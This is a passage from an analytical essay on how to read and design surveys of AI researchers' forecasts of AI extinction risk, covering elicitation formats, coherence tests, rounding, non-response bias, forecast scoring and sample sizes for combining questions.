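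The reply is weaker against the possibility that the question format shifts the whole scale of answers. The median graduate in the public survey wrote 5%, rather than rounding a tiny number up to 1%, and people from the same sample then gave odds of 1 in 15 million. Grace asked how anyone with such a small estimate would get to 5%. This survey provides at least one real case, though the mechanism is unclear.

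Grace also argues that if seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who think more about AI risk would come across such examples and give lower numbers. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to think about it, and thinking about AI doesn't necessarily involve comparing it with rare events such as lightning strikes. The comparison could also be evidence that the questions don't measure beliefs, because respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of advanced AI had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. They may share their colleagues' view, or 5% may be what people tend to write when they consider something unlikely but possible.

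Finally, she thought it premature to reject ESPAI's numbers because she knew of only one observation of the effect when she wrote in 2025. She adds that even a widespread effect wouldn't show that the lower answers are better. Both points are fair. The format also probably affects researchers less than the public, because they have more practice with numbers and many had views about AI before the survey. But the effect in the public survey was so large that a much smaller one could still change researchers' answers substantially. If switching to odds lowered their answers by three orders of magnitude instead of the public's six, a median of 5% would become 0.005%.

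Other public surveys also suggest that such answers are unstable, although they aren't replications because they don't compare the two formats. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked several online samples for the chance of extinction within 50 years and let them choose from a list of options. Two samples of more than 200 people saw the same wording, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. In a 2018 survey, 395 Americans typed a percentage instead. Their median for the next 100 years was 5%, the same as in the XPT's public survey, and only 4% of them entered anything between 0% and 1%. Typing a percentage therefore seems to discourage very small answers.

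Offering ranges as answers can hide differences between small probabilities. The lowest option that Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who thought the chance was 4% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in 30 million.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among five topics for later tournaments. The most useful test for ESPAI would be to randomly assign respondents to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Even one extra question, asking whether extinction is more or less likely than being killed by lightning, would help identify inconsistent answers, such as putting extinction at 5% but calling it the less likely of the two.

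### Three questions about extinction

Coherence tests check whether people's answers follow the rules of probability. The simplest test uses the rule that the chance of something happening by 2050 can't be lower than the chance of it happening by 2040. In the 2023 wave, 196 respondents (7%) broke this rule at least once, and AI Impacts removed those answers.

This test misses some people who misread the question. Suppose a respondent thinks she should divide 100% among three periods and enters 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years. The numbers rise, so she passes, although the cumulative probabilities she meant are 20%, 50% and 100%. AI Impacts looked for answers adding up to 100% only among the 196 people who had failed the first test, and found seven.

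ESPAI's three randomly assigned versions of the extinction question allow a more important test. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

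| Version, 2023 wave | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Grace argues that because every version had a median of at least 5%, the median respondent overall must believe the general risk is at least 5%. The argument has three premises. The first is that random assignment made the three groups alike, so each group's answers represent the whole population. The second is that the two narrower events are part of the general one, since a disaster that happens within 100 years or comes from losing control is still a disaster. The third is that each respondent is coherent, giving the general event at least as high a probability as either narrower event.

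If these premises hold, the conclusion follows even for medians. At least half of the population would give the narrower event 5% or more, and those people would have to give the general event 5% or more too, so its median couldn't be below 5%.

But the same argument, applied to the control version's median of 10%, implies that the general median should be at least 10%, and it was 5%. Since the argument is valid, either the difference is due to chance or at least one premise is false.

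The difference between the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. Their means differ by 3.2 points, which is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. In 2022 the control version also had a higher mean (20.5% versus 15.7%) and median (10% versus 5%). Random assignment justifies the first premise, so the other two are the ones in doubt.

People may have given the narrower event a higher probability because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Or they may have read the control version as a conditional question, asking how likely extinction is if humans are unable to control AI. Suppose a respondent sees a 40% chance of losing control and a 25% chance of extinction if that happens (invented numbers). She should answer 10%, but on the conditional reading she would answer 25%. Her answers would then be coherent,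 and the mistake would be the assumption that she was estimating the probability of a narrower event. Think-aloud interviews could distinguish these explanations.

The medians make the failure look larger than it is. The share of people giving at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the control version. Because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, this difference of four percentage points doubled the median from 5% to 10%.

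Grace's conclusion holds without her inference, because 1,321 people, a random sample of the respondents, answered the general version and gave a median of 5%. The data don't support using answers to one version to work out what people would have said to another. A coherent person's answer to the control version would be a lower limit on her estimate of the general risk, but the respondents as a group didn't answer that way. Treating the control version's 10% median as a lower limit would suggest that researchers put the general risk at 10% or more in 2023, when those asked about it gave a median of 5%.

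The mean for the 100-year version is below the general one, so it gives no sign of incoherence, although chance could explain the difference. The Portfolio report doesn't show whether the problem with the control version continued in 2024. The mean that year was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three together, so the two narrower versions combined must have averaged about 18%. In 2023 their combined average was also close to the general mean (16.9% against 16.2%), even though one version was above it and the other below.

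All of these comparisons are between different people. Comparing each person's own answers is a stronger test, and it is possible because almost everyone also divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI. AI Impacts gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a coherent respondent should give that outcome at least as high a probability as she gives extinction, unless she thinks AI is more dangerous if HLMI is never built. Yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the mean for every version of the extinction question. An analyst can use the anonymised answers from AI Impacts to count how many individuals broke this rule and recalculate any combined estimate without them.

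### Rounded answers and 50%

Rounding makes the median jump from 5% to 10%, which also exaggerates the change between the last two waves. The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the share of respondents who answered at least 10%, pooled across the three versions, rose only from about 47% to 51%. For questions like these, the share of answers above a threshold describes changes in opinion better than the median does.

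Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using each person's answers to many questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds. If someone answers everything in multiples of 10, an analyst can treat her "10%" as anything from 5% to 15%. If another of her answers is 12%, she probably rounds less, and the analyst can use a narrower interval. Each ESPAI respondent gives several probabilities, so the method could work with the released data.

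A reader who has only the published results can allow for rounding when describing them. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% writes "10%" for any belief from 7.5% to 12.5%. The 51% who gave at least 10% in 2024 may therefore include some people whose real estimate is 8%.

Some respondents write 50% because they have no opinion, as Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) described in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*. An unusually large number of 50s, compared with 40s and 60s, suggests this is happening. If one respondent in twenty writes 50% for this reason and the rest average 15%, the mean rises from 15% to 16.75%. The median will move much less.

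A follow-up question can help separate the two meanings. Kestin and Soares asked their audience how confident they were in their probability, on a scale that started at "pure guess". But confidence ratings may fail to identify some people who have no considered view. In the 2018 survey of 395 Americans, the median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 out of 100, even though 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never thought about the subject.

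### Asking the same people again

Test–retest reliability is how consistently people answer the same question when asked again. Measuring it can reveal answers that people make up on the spot, which the other tests may miss. If respondents' beliefs haven't changed and they don't remember their first answers, the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates the question's reliability.

None of the surveys of AI risk discussed so far provides a clean test of this kind. AI Impacts doesn't publish data linking the same person's answers across waves. LEAP's panellists answered its question on AI's effect on society twice, but nine months apart, and many could have had good reason to change their minds in that time. Kestin and Soares repeated their question within an evening, but with a persuasive talk in between. Field's experiment comes closest. In one part of it, about 22 people rated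 the same statements before and after reading an ordinary news article, but the group was very small and its members could easily have remembered their first ratings.

Forecasting researchers have used a better design for other subjects. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys. Everyone received two sets of six questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats reversed. People who had given probabilities for fixed values now gave values for fixed probabilities, and vice versa. Using this design for HLMI would show whether individuals contradict themselves between the two formats, which ESPAI can't show because it compares separate groups. To measure reliability alone, some participants would have to see the same format twice.

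With three rounds, an analyst can also separate unreliable answers from real changes of mind. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on, then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

This works because random error lowers all three correlations equally, while real change builds up over time and lowers the correlation between the first and third rounds the most. For example, if answers have a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring rounds and 0.5 between the first and third (invented figures), the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72. The formula assumes that the question is equally reliable each time and that people forget their earlier answers. LEAP could use this method because its panel already answers regularly.

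### How these problems affect a combined estimate

When the share of researchers who hold a view depends on the question's wording, so do the limits on how many hold both that view and another. Suppose 60% of researchers count as expecting HLMI "near" under one wording and 35% under another, and 51% consider AI dangerous. The share who hold both views is between 11% and 51% under the first wording and between 0% and 35% under the second. If nobody knows which wording is better, the official has to report a range of 0% to 51%.

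Rounding near a threshold has a similar effect. The 2024 ESPAI totals implied that at least 17% of researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance and didn't choose slower progress. If 15% of researchers answered exactly 10% and half of those had rounded up from a lower belief (both figures are invented), the share who believed the chance was at least 10% would drop from 51% to 43.5%, and the lower limit would fall from 17% to 9.5%.

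Multiplying probabilities compounds their errors. If the wording makes people overstate each of six conditional probabilities by 10% of its value, the product is 77% too high (1.1⁶ = 1.77). The effect of an error also depends on which average is used. Suppose a quarter of respondents write 1% when they mean 0.0001%. Correcting their answers would barely change the mean and median of all the answers, but it would make the geometric mean about ten times lower.

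When the same people answer both questions, careless answers weaken the correlation between them and pull the overlap towards what it would be if the views were unrelated. For example, half of a sample might hold each of two views, with 40% holding both, compared with 25% if the views were unrelated. If a fifth of the respondents answer the second question at random, with the same even split between yes and no, the observed overlap is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 25%, or 37%.

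Comparisons between answers to the same wording are more robust than the absolute answers. The HLMI and FAOL dates are decades apart, but both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and again by 2024. In 2023, even the ESPAI format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Similarly, if a change of format raised or lowered everyone's answers without changing their order, a rank correlation between fear of AI and some other view would stay the same.

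The ratio between two medians can also stay similar when the answer format changes. In the XPT's public survey, the median chance of extinction from AI was 40% of the median chance of extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Both medians were more than half a million times lower in the odds format.

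## Judging who answered and how accurate they are

Answers to even a clear question can misrepresent a population if most of the people invited don't respond. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in ESPAI, so anyone who quotes the results has to judge whether the other 85% share the respondents' views. Anyone who uses the answers as evidence about the danger itself, and not only about opinion, also has to judge how well the respondents can forecast.

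### People who never respond and people who skip questions

Survey researchers distinguish unit non-response, where an invited person answers nothing, from item non-response, where a participant skips a question or stops early. The same arithmetic gives the worst case for both. Let r be the share of people who answered and p the share of those who hold some view. The people who didn't answer could all reject the view or all hold it, so its share π among everyone invited must satisfy

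r × p ≤ π ≤ r × p + (1 − r)

If 15% respond and 40% of them hold the view, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The ordinary margin of error for 2,778 respondents is less than 2 points either way. A larger sample with the same response rate would shrink that margin but not the 85-point range. Any narrower estimate therefore depends on an argument about who responds.

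Skipped questions were a much smaller problem in ESPAI. Grace reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a standard question in 2023 answered it. At that rate, a 40% result could mean anything from 38% to 42% of those who saw the question, depending on how the people who skipped it would have answered. Dropout was a bigger problem in 2022. Sandkühler and colleagues report that only 73% of participants finished that survey, compared with 95% in 2023. For a question at the end of the 2022 survey, a 40% result could mean anything from 29% to 56% of those who started, so a change between the two surveys could partly reflect who stayed to the end.

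The worst case for unit non-response supposes that the 85% are unanimous, which nobody believes. A more useful calculation starts from a difference in response rates. If people who hold the view are k times as likely to respond as people who don't, then

π = p ÷ (p + k(1 − p))

| How much likelier people with the view are to respond (k) | Population share behind a published 40% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
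| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| Twice | 25% |
| Three times | 18% |

The reader can then ask which values of k are plausible for a given survey.

### The argument over ESPAI's respondents

Grace argues that ESPAI's risk figures aren't inflated, and she points first to how researchers are invited. AI Impacts writes to each researcher individually and in 2023 described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It pays respondents $50 so that people with no special interest in the subject have a reason to take part. In 2022 she tried different logos and affiliations on the invitation, hoping to raise the response rate, and saw no systematic effect. She thinks she would have noticed if names connected with AI safety had notably encouraged people to take part, but concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

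People could still have left because they disliked the questions, and about 15% of those who looked at them left without answering any. Those who left could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Hardly anyone who started answering quit later, so Grace infers that few people stayed away because they had guessed the content. If questions about extinction put many researchers off, more of them should have quit on reaching those questions.

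AI Impacts also looked up the characteristics of many non-respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they were only about a tenth of the population, so even if the share of women holding some view were 20 points lower than the share of men, counting women in their true proportion would change the total by less than a point. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. Since that group expected HLMI earlier and gave higher estimates of risk, their lower participation would make the published HLMI dates too late and the risk estimates too low.

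Her best argument is that respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else. Such people are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of AI. Another 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, removing them would lower the share giving that chance from 57.8% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

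This rules out the idea that a crowd of activists produced the result. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that sceptics stayed away, and Scientific American found a prominent one who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people who fear existential risk, "as in previous years". Even when the invitation is vague, someone who already knows the survey series can tell what it is about. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies from thousands of non-respondents are too few to show how common this is.

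Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His answers are in the data, so his case bears on whether a number from someone who rejects the question expresses a belief, rather than on non-response.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers' requests for work. She suspects that people who get less e-mail, or who are keener to make their voices heard, are more likely to reply, which would favour junior researchers. This is less of a worry because Sandkühler and colleagues found in ESPAI's data that seniority made little difference to the chance people gave extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts doesn't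 invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences. A higher response rate wouldn't fix that, because those authors were invited only if they had also published at one of the six venues.

Even a modest response bias could move the 5% median, though both sides tend to argue about massive bias. 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 42.2% gave less. The population median drops below 5% if the first group was more than 1.37 times as likely to respond, for instance at rates of 17.5% and 12.5%. Response rates for men and women differed by a larger ratio than that. If everyone who looked at the questions and left would have given less than 5%, including them would lower the share at or above 5% to 49%.

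Non-response bias would have to be much larger for the population median to be far below the survey median. In the 2024 wave, going by the quartiles Hanania cites, about a quarter of respondents put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 1% or less. For the population median to be 1%, people with higher estimates would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the rest. Nothing that AI Impacts measured comes close to that. It is therefore reasonable to say that a typical AI researcher puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent or more, but ordinary non-response bias could account for the difference between 3%, 5% and 10%. The 2024 results need a little more caution, because the response rate that year was only about 10%.

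### A larger survey with a lower response rate

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran a survey with more respondents than any wave of ESPAI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation first published the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed them further in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The team took authors' names from 43,325 AI papers on a preprint server and invited a random selection of them.

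| | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 99,516 authors of preprints |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Started | 15% | 7.6% |
| Finished | 14% | 5.3% |
| People in the analysis | 2,778 | 4,260 |

Grace compares ESPAI's 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, but the 4% counts only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, while the 15% counts everyone who answered any question. The London survey's rate was about half of ESPAI's when both count everyone who started, and somewhat over a third of ESPAI's when both count only those who finished. The London team kept only completed questionnaires with a ticked consent form, which excluded about a fifth of the completed ones.

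The extra respondents reduce sampling error from about 1.8 points to 1.5 for a 40% result, which hardly matters, while the worst-case range, which allows for any views among non-respondents, gets wider. In the London survey, 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The analysis included only 4.3% of invitees, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.4% to 96%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection but, unlike AI Impacts, don't report a comparison with non-respondents.

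They also think ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk, compared with 11% about malicious use and 9% about misinformation.

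The 3% is compatible with ESPAI's 2024 wave, in which half of the respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer could carry up to three labels, so the share mentioning at least one of these three subjects is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Responsible AI UK accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is incomplete for this reason.

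The two surveys didn't share a question on risk, so the larger one neither supports nor refutes ESPAI's figures. Similar answers to a shared question would have been good evidence that neither sample was badly skewed, because the teams recruited in very different ways.

### How non-response can create a correlation

Non-response can also distort the relation between two views, even when the total for each is correct, which makes their overlap harder to estimate. In an invented population of 1,000 researchers, half say that advanced AI is near, half say that it is dangerous, and the two answers are unrelated.

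| Invented | Both | Only "near" | Only "dangerous" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Response rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Respondents | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Among the 150 respondents, half say "near" and half say "dangerous", as in the population. But a third of them hold both views, compared with a quarter of the population, and the correlation between the answers is 0.33 instead of zero. This could happen if researchers with a firm overall view, either that AI is about to become dangerous or that the whole subject is hype, are keener to respond, while those with mixed views have less to say and ignore the e-mail.

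In general, the odds ratio among respondents equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by

(rate for both × rate for neither) ÷ (rate for only "near" × rate for only "dangerous")

which is 4 in this example. The formula also has a reassuring side. Suppose that saying "near" doubles a person's chance of responding and saying "dangerous" doubles it again, so that the four rates are 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Now 67% of respondents hold each view, and both totals are badly wrong. The multiplier is 1, however, and the answers are still unrelated. Checking the totals against a reliable outside source is therefore no test of an association. Selection can also weaken a correlation, as it may have done among the attendees of the 2026 summit.

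AI Impacts' comparison with non-respondents can't detect this kind of distortion, because it covers characteristics such as gender and country, not combinations of opinions. An analyst using an association from the released 2023 data should check whether it also holds among respondents who had thought little about the subject. If it appears only among the most engaged, it may be true only of people who like to answer such surveys.

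### Scoring a forecast

A representative sample of researchers could still be wrong about AI. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, and ESPAI's general extinction question has no deadline at all. Survey designers therefore ask the same people about events that will happen or not within a few years, and score those answers. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

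B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. If an event has a true chance q and a forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't control the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals q. So she does best by giving the probability she believes.

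Raw Brier scores mean little to most readers. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a rescaled version, the Brier Index, for its comparison of AI and human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing 50% scores 50% on this index, perfect foresight scores 100%, and the ranking of forecasters stays the same. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, also notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. The same is true of any young forecasting project.

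### The first results from the XPT

The XPT is the best test so far of whether people who disagree about extinction differ in forecasting skill. Its 169 participants faced 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those 38 were about AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

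The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the tournament's third percentile.

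Equal overall accuracy concealed different errors by subject. Both groups expected too little from AI, the superforecasters especially.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
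| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also forecast a lower cost for green hydrogen than the superforecasters did, and the actual cost was higher than both forecasts. The experts had also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts less wrong.

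This gives the experts some advantage on the speed of AI progress, but less than four independent results would. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which such rules predict easily. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Still, the gain from aggregation supports a point Sandkühler and colleagues make in defence of ESPAI. They argue that its respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from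 the truth on many questions, but that the average of many poor forecasts can be fairly good.

For readers of risk surveys, the most important finding is that forecasters' accuracy had little relation to how worried they were. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

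This doesn't prove that skill and fear are unrelated. If all 169 people counted, the margin of error on each correlation would be about 0.15 either way. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise shrinks correlations. If half of the variation in scores came from luck (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14 and could easily be missed. But a strong correlation would have been visible, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters share its view.

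### LEAP's first misses

LEAP began only in June 2025, so few of its questions can have resolved. One forecast has turned out far too low. In LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score by an AI model on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

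The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Models could score lower on later sets, although the institute says that the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless. A reader of the institute's post added that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved. When the panel was answering, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The best models as a group therefore already had a combined score of 20%, and GPT-5.2 added two problems to the total.

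A sound median forecast should be too low about half the time, so one miss wouldn't count for much. This one is informative because AI took only weeks to reach the level the median expert had forecast for 2030, and because the XPT's forecasts had erred in the same direction. LEAP's medians for AI capabilities are therefore probably on the slow side, though this may not be true of every panellist's forecasts. A quarter of the superforecasters, for instance, expected at least 60% by 2030. The miss also doesn't show that LEAP's 2% forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is too low, since that depends on much else besides coding ability.

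### Scoring people on what others will answer

Survey designers can score answers about the distant future sooner by comparing them with other people's answers instead of with the eventual outcome. LEAP's scenario question does this by asking panellists to forecast how the panel will vote in 2030. A survey about extinction by 2100 could similarly score forecasters within weeks by asking each of them to predict the median estimate of a separate group.

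Scoring a forecaster on how well she predicts another group's median rewards honesty only if she expects that group to work hard and come close to the truth. Her best guess of their median is then also her best guess of the risk. But suppose she thinks they are mistaken, and puts the risk at 20% while expecting their median to be 4%. Under squared-error scoring, her best answer is 4%, so the data don't include her own estimate.

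The method would have had a drawback on the XPT's question about the Mathematical Olympiad. A participant might, for example, have given AI a 60% chance of winning gold by 2025.

| | Brier score on the outcome | Squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented participant who said 60% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Participant who said 2.3% | 0.95 | 0 |

Lower scores are better in both columns, so the two methods rank these people in opposite orders. Scoring against others' answers penalises a forecaster who sees something the rest have missed.

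The method can also lead people to repeat a well-known number regardless of what they believe. If everyone knows that surveys of AI researchers report 5%, and everyone is trying to predict others' answers, 5% is a safe answer. The resulting agreement is no evidence about the risk. The method does measure how well people understand each other's opinions, and it gives them a reason to think about arguments they would otherwise dismiss.

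### From short-range accuracy to 2100

A good record on short questions shows the official that a forecaster pays attention to evidence and that her probabilities are well calibrated, so that events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. This partly answers the worry that people write down percentages without any definite belief behind them.

That record covers much shorter periods than the forecasts for 2100, though. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. When the XPT's participants forecast the risks for 2100, the end of the century was 78 years away, about 95 times as far as 300 days. According to Astral Codex Ten's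 *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still have to find out how that accuracy declines on other kinds of question. Researchers have yet to find this out for human forecasters too.

The resolved questions differ from questions about extinction in subject as well as time horizon. Rules that predict no change did well in the XPT partly because rare events rarely happen. Such a rule would give extinction a 0% chance every year and score perfectly until extinction happened. Short-term questions about AI also test only the first part of most arguments about catastrophe. Answers to them can show who understood how fast AI would improve, but none of the resolved questions tested the chance of disaster once very capable systems exist. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' long debate disagreed far more about that chance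 than about whether such systems would arrive.

Small probabilities also make forecasters' accuracy harder to compare. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance on each of a series of questions, another gives 5%, and the true chance is 5%. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0016 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.017. The expected advantage would equal the usual margin of error only after about 450 independent questions. Nobody has a record that long on risks resembling an AI catastrophe.

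Because the two groups' scores were equal, the official can't use accuracy to choose between the XPT's medians for extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The superforecasters made larger errors on AI progress, which is a reason to discount their dates. It is a weaker reason to discount their low estimate of the danger, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think it safe. She should report both figures and say which group each came from.

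More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he hasn't, both scores will be below 0.01, so a yes would be much stronger evidence against the low estimates of AI progress than a no would be for them.

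## Planning a survey whose answers can be combined

Once a survey has closed, no method can recover the overlap between two questions if no respondent was asked both. Someone designing the next survey can prevent many of the difficulties the official has met by deciding beforehand which answers must come from the same people, often without making the questionnaire longer.

### Starting from the finished statement

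The designer should start by writing the sentence she hopes to publish, with a blank for the number. For the official, it might be "__% of AI researchers think HLMI will more likely than not arrive by 2045 and give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment." To fill in the blank, every respondent must answer both questions, and the question on dates must yield a probability for 2045. ESPAI's fixed-years format asks about 10, 20 and 40 years from the survey date, so the calendar years change with every wave. As AI Impacts points out, this means that even comparing fixed-years answers from two waves requires fitted curves. Naming a calendar year in the question would avoid this.

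The data a survey should collect depends on the claims it is meant to support. Testing whether researchers who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner also see more danger requires a correlation, preferably calculated from exact answers rather than broad ranges. Estimating how many people hold three particular views requires respondents who answered all three questions, because the number who hold each pair of views doesn't determine the number who hold all three.

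A small mismatch between questions can prevent their answers from being combined. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain that the HLMI question uses 40 years while the others use 50 because of a mistake in an earlier wave, which they kept for consistency. As a result, nobody can directly pool the fixed-years answers on HLMI and FAOL at the longest horizon.

The designer should also list the important pairs of questions before she sees any answers, as part of a preregistered analysis like the one for ESPAI's 2023 wave. Thirty questions make 435 pairs, and even if no two answers were related, about 22 pairs would look significant at the usual 5% level.

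### How many people answer both questions

AI Impacts keeps ESPAI to a median of about 16 minutes by giving each person only some of the questions. The cost is that the number of people who answer any particular pair falls faster than the length of the questionnaire. If one question goes to a share a of n respondents and another goes independently to a share b, the expected number who get both is

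n × a × b

If one ESPAI question goes to 25% of 2,778 people and another to 5%, both within the survey's usual range, about 35 people answer both. Halving the share who get each question halves the length of each person's questionnaire but leaves only a quarter as many people answering both questions in a pair. The 2024 wave had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so with the same two shares about 20 people would answer both.

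To find out how many people are enough, the designer has to choose the weakest association she wants to detect. For a correlation of r, the required number is approximately

n = (2.8 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Power is the chance of finding a significant association if the true correlation is r. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 people, 0.2 takes about 190, and 0.3 takes about 85.

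With 35 people, an observed correlation of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.42, and the survey would detect a true correlation of 0.1 only about 9% of the time. Estimates of how many people hold two views at once would be little better. If 20% of the 35 both wanted slower progress and gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 7% to 33%. The 2024 totals already limit the share to between 0% and 34%.

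Some question pairs in ESPAI's 2023 wave did much better. The counts below are calculated from the published number of answers to each question, assuming that respondents received questions purely at random.

| Pair of questions, 2023 wave | People who answered both, approximately | Weakest correlation detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Date of HLMI, and how good or bad its outcome will be | 1,700 | 0.07 |
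| Date of HLMI, and the general extinction question | 800 | 0.10 |
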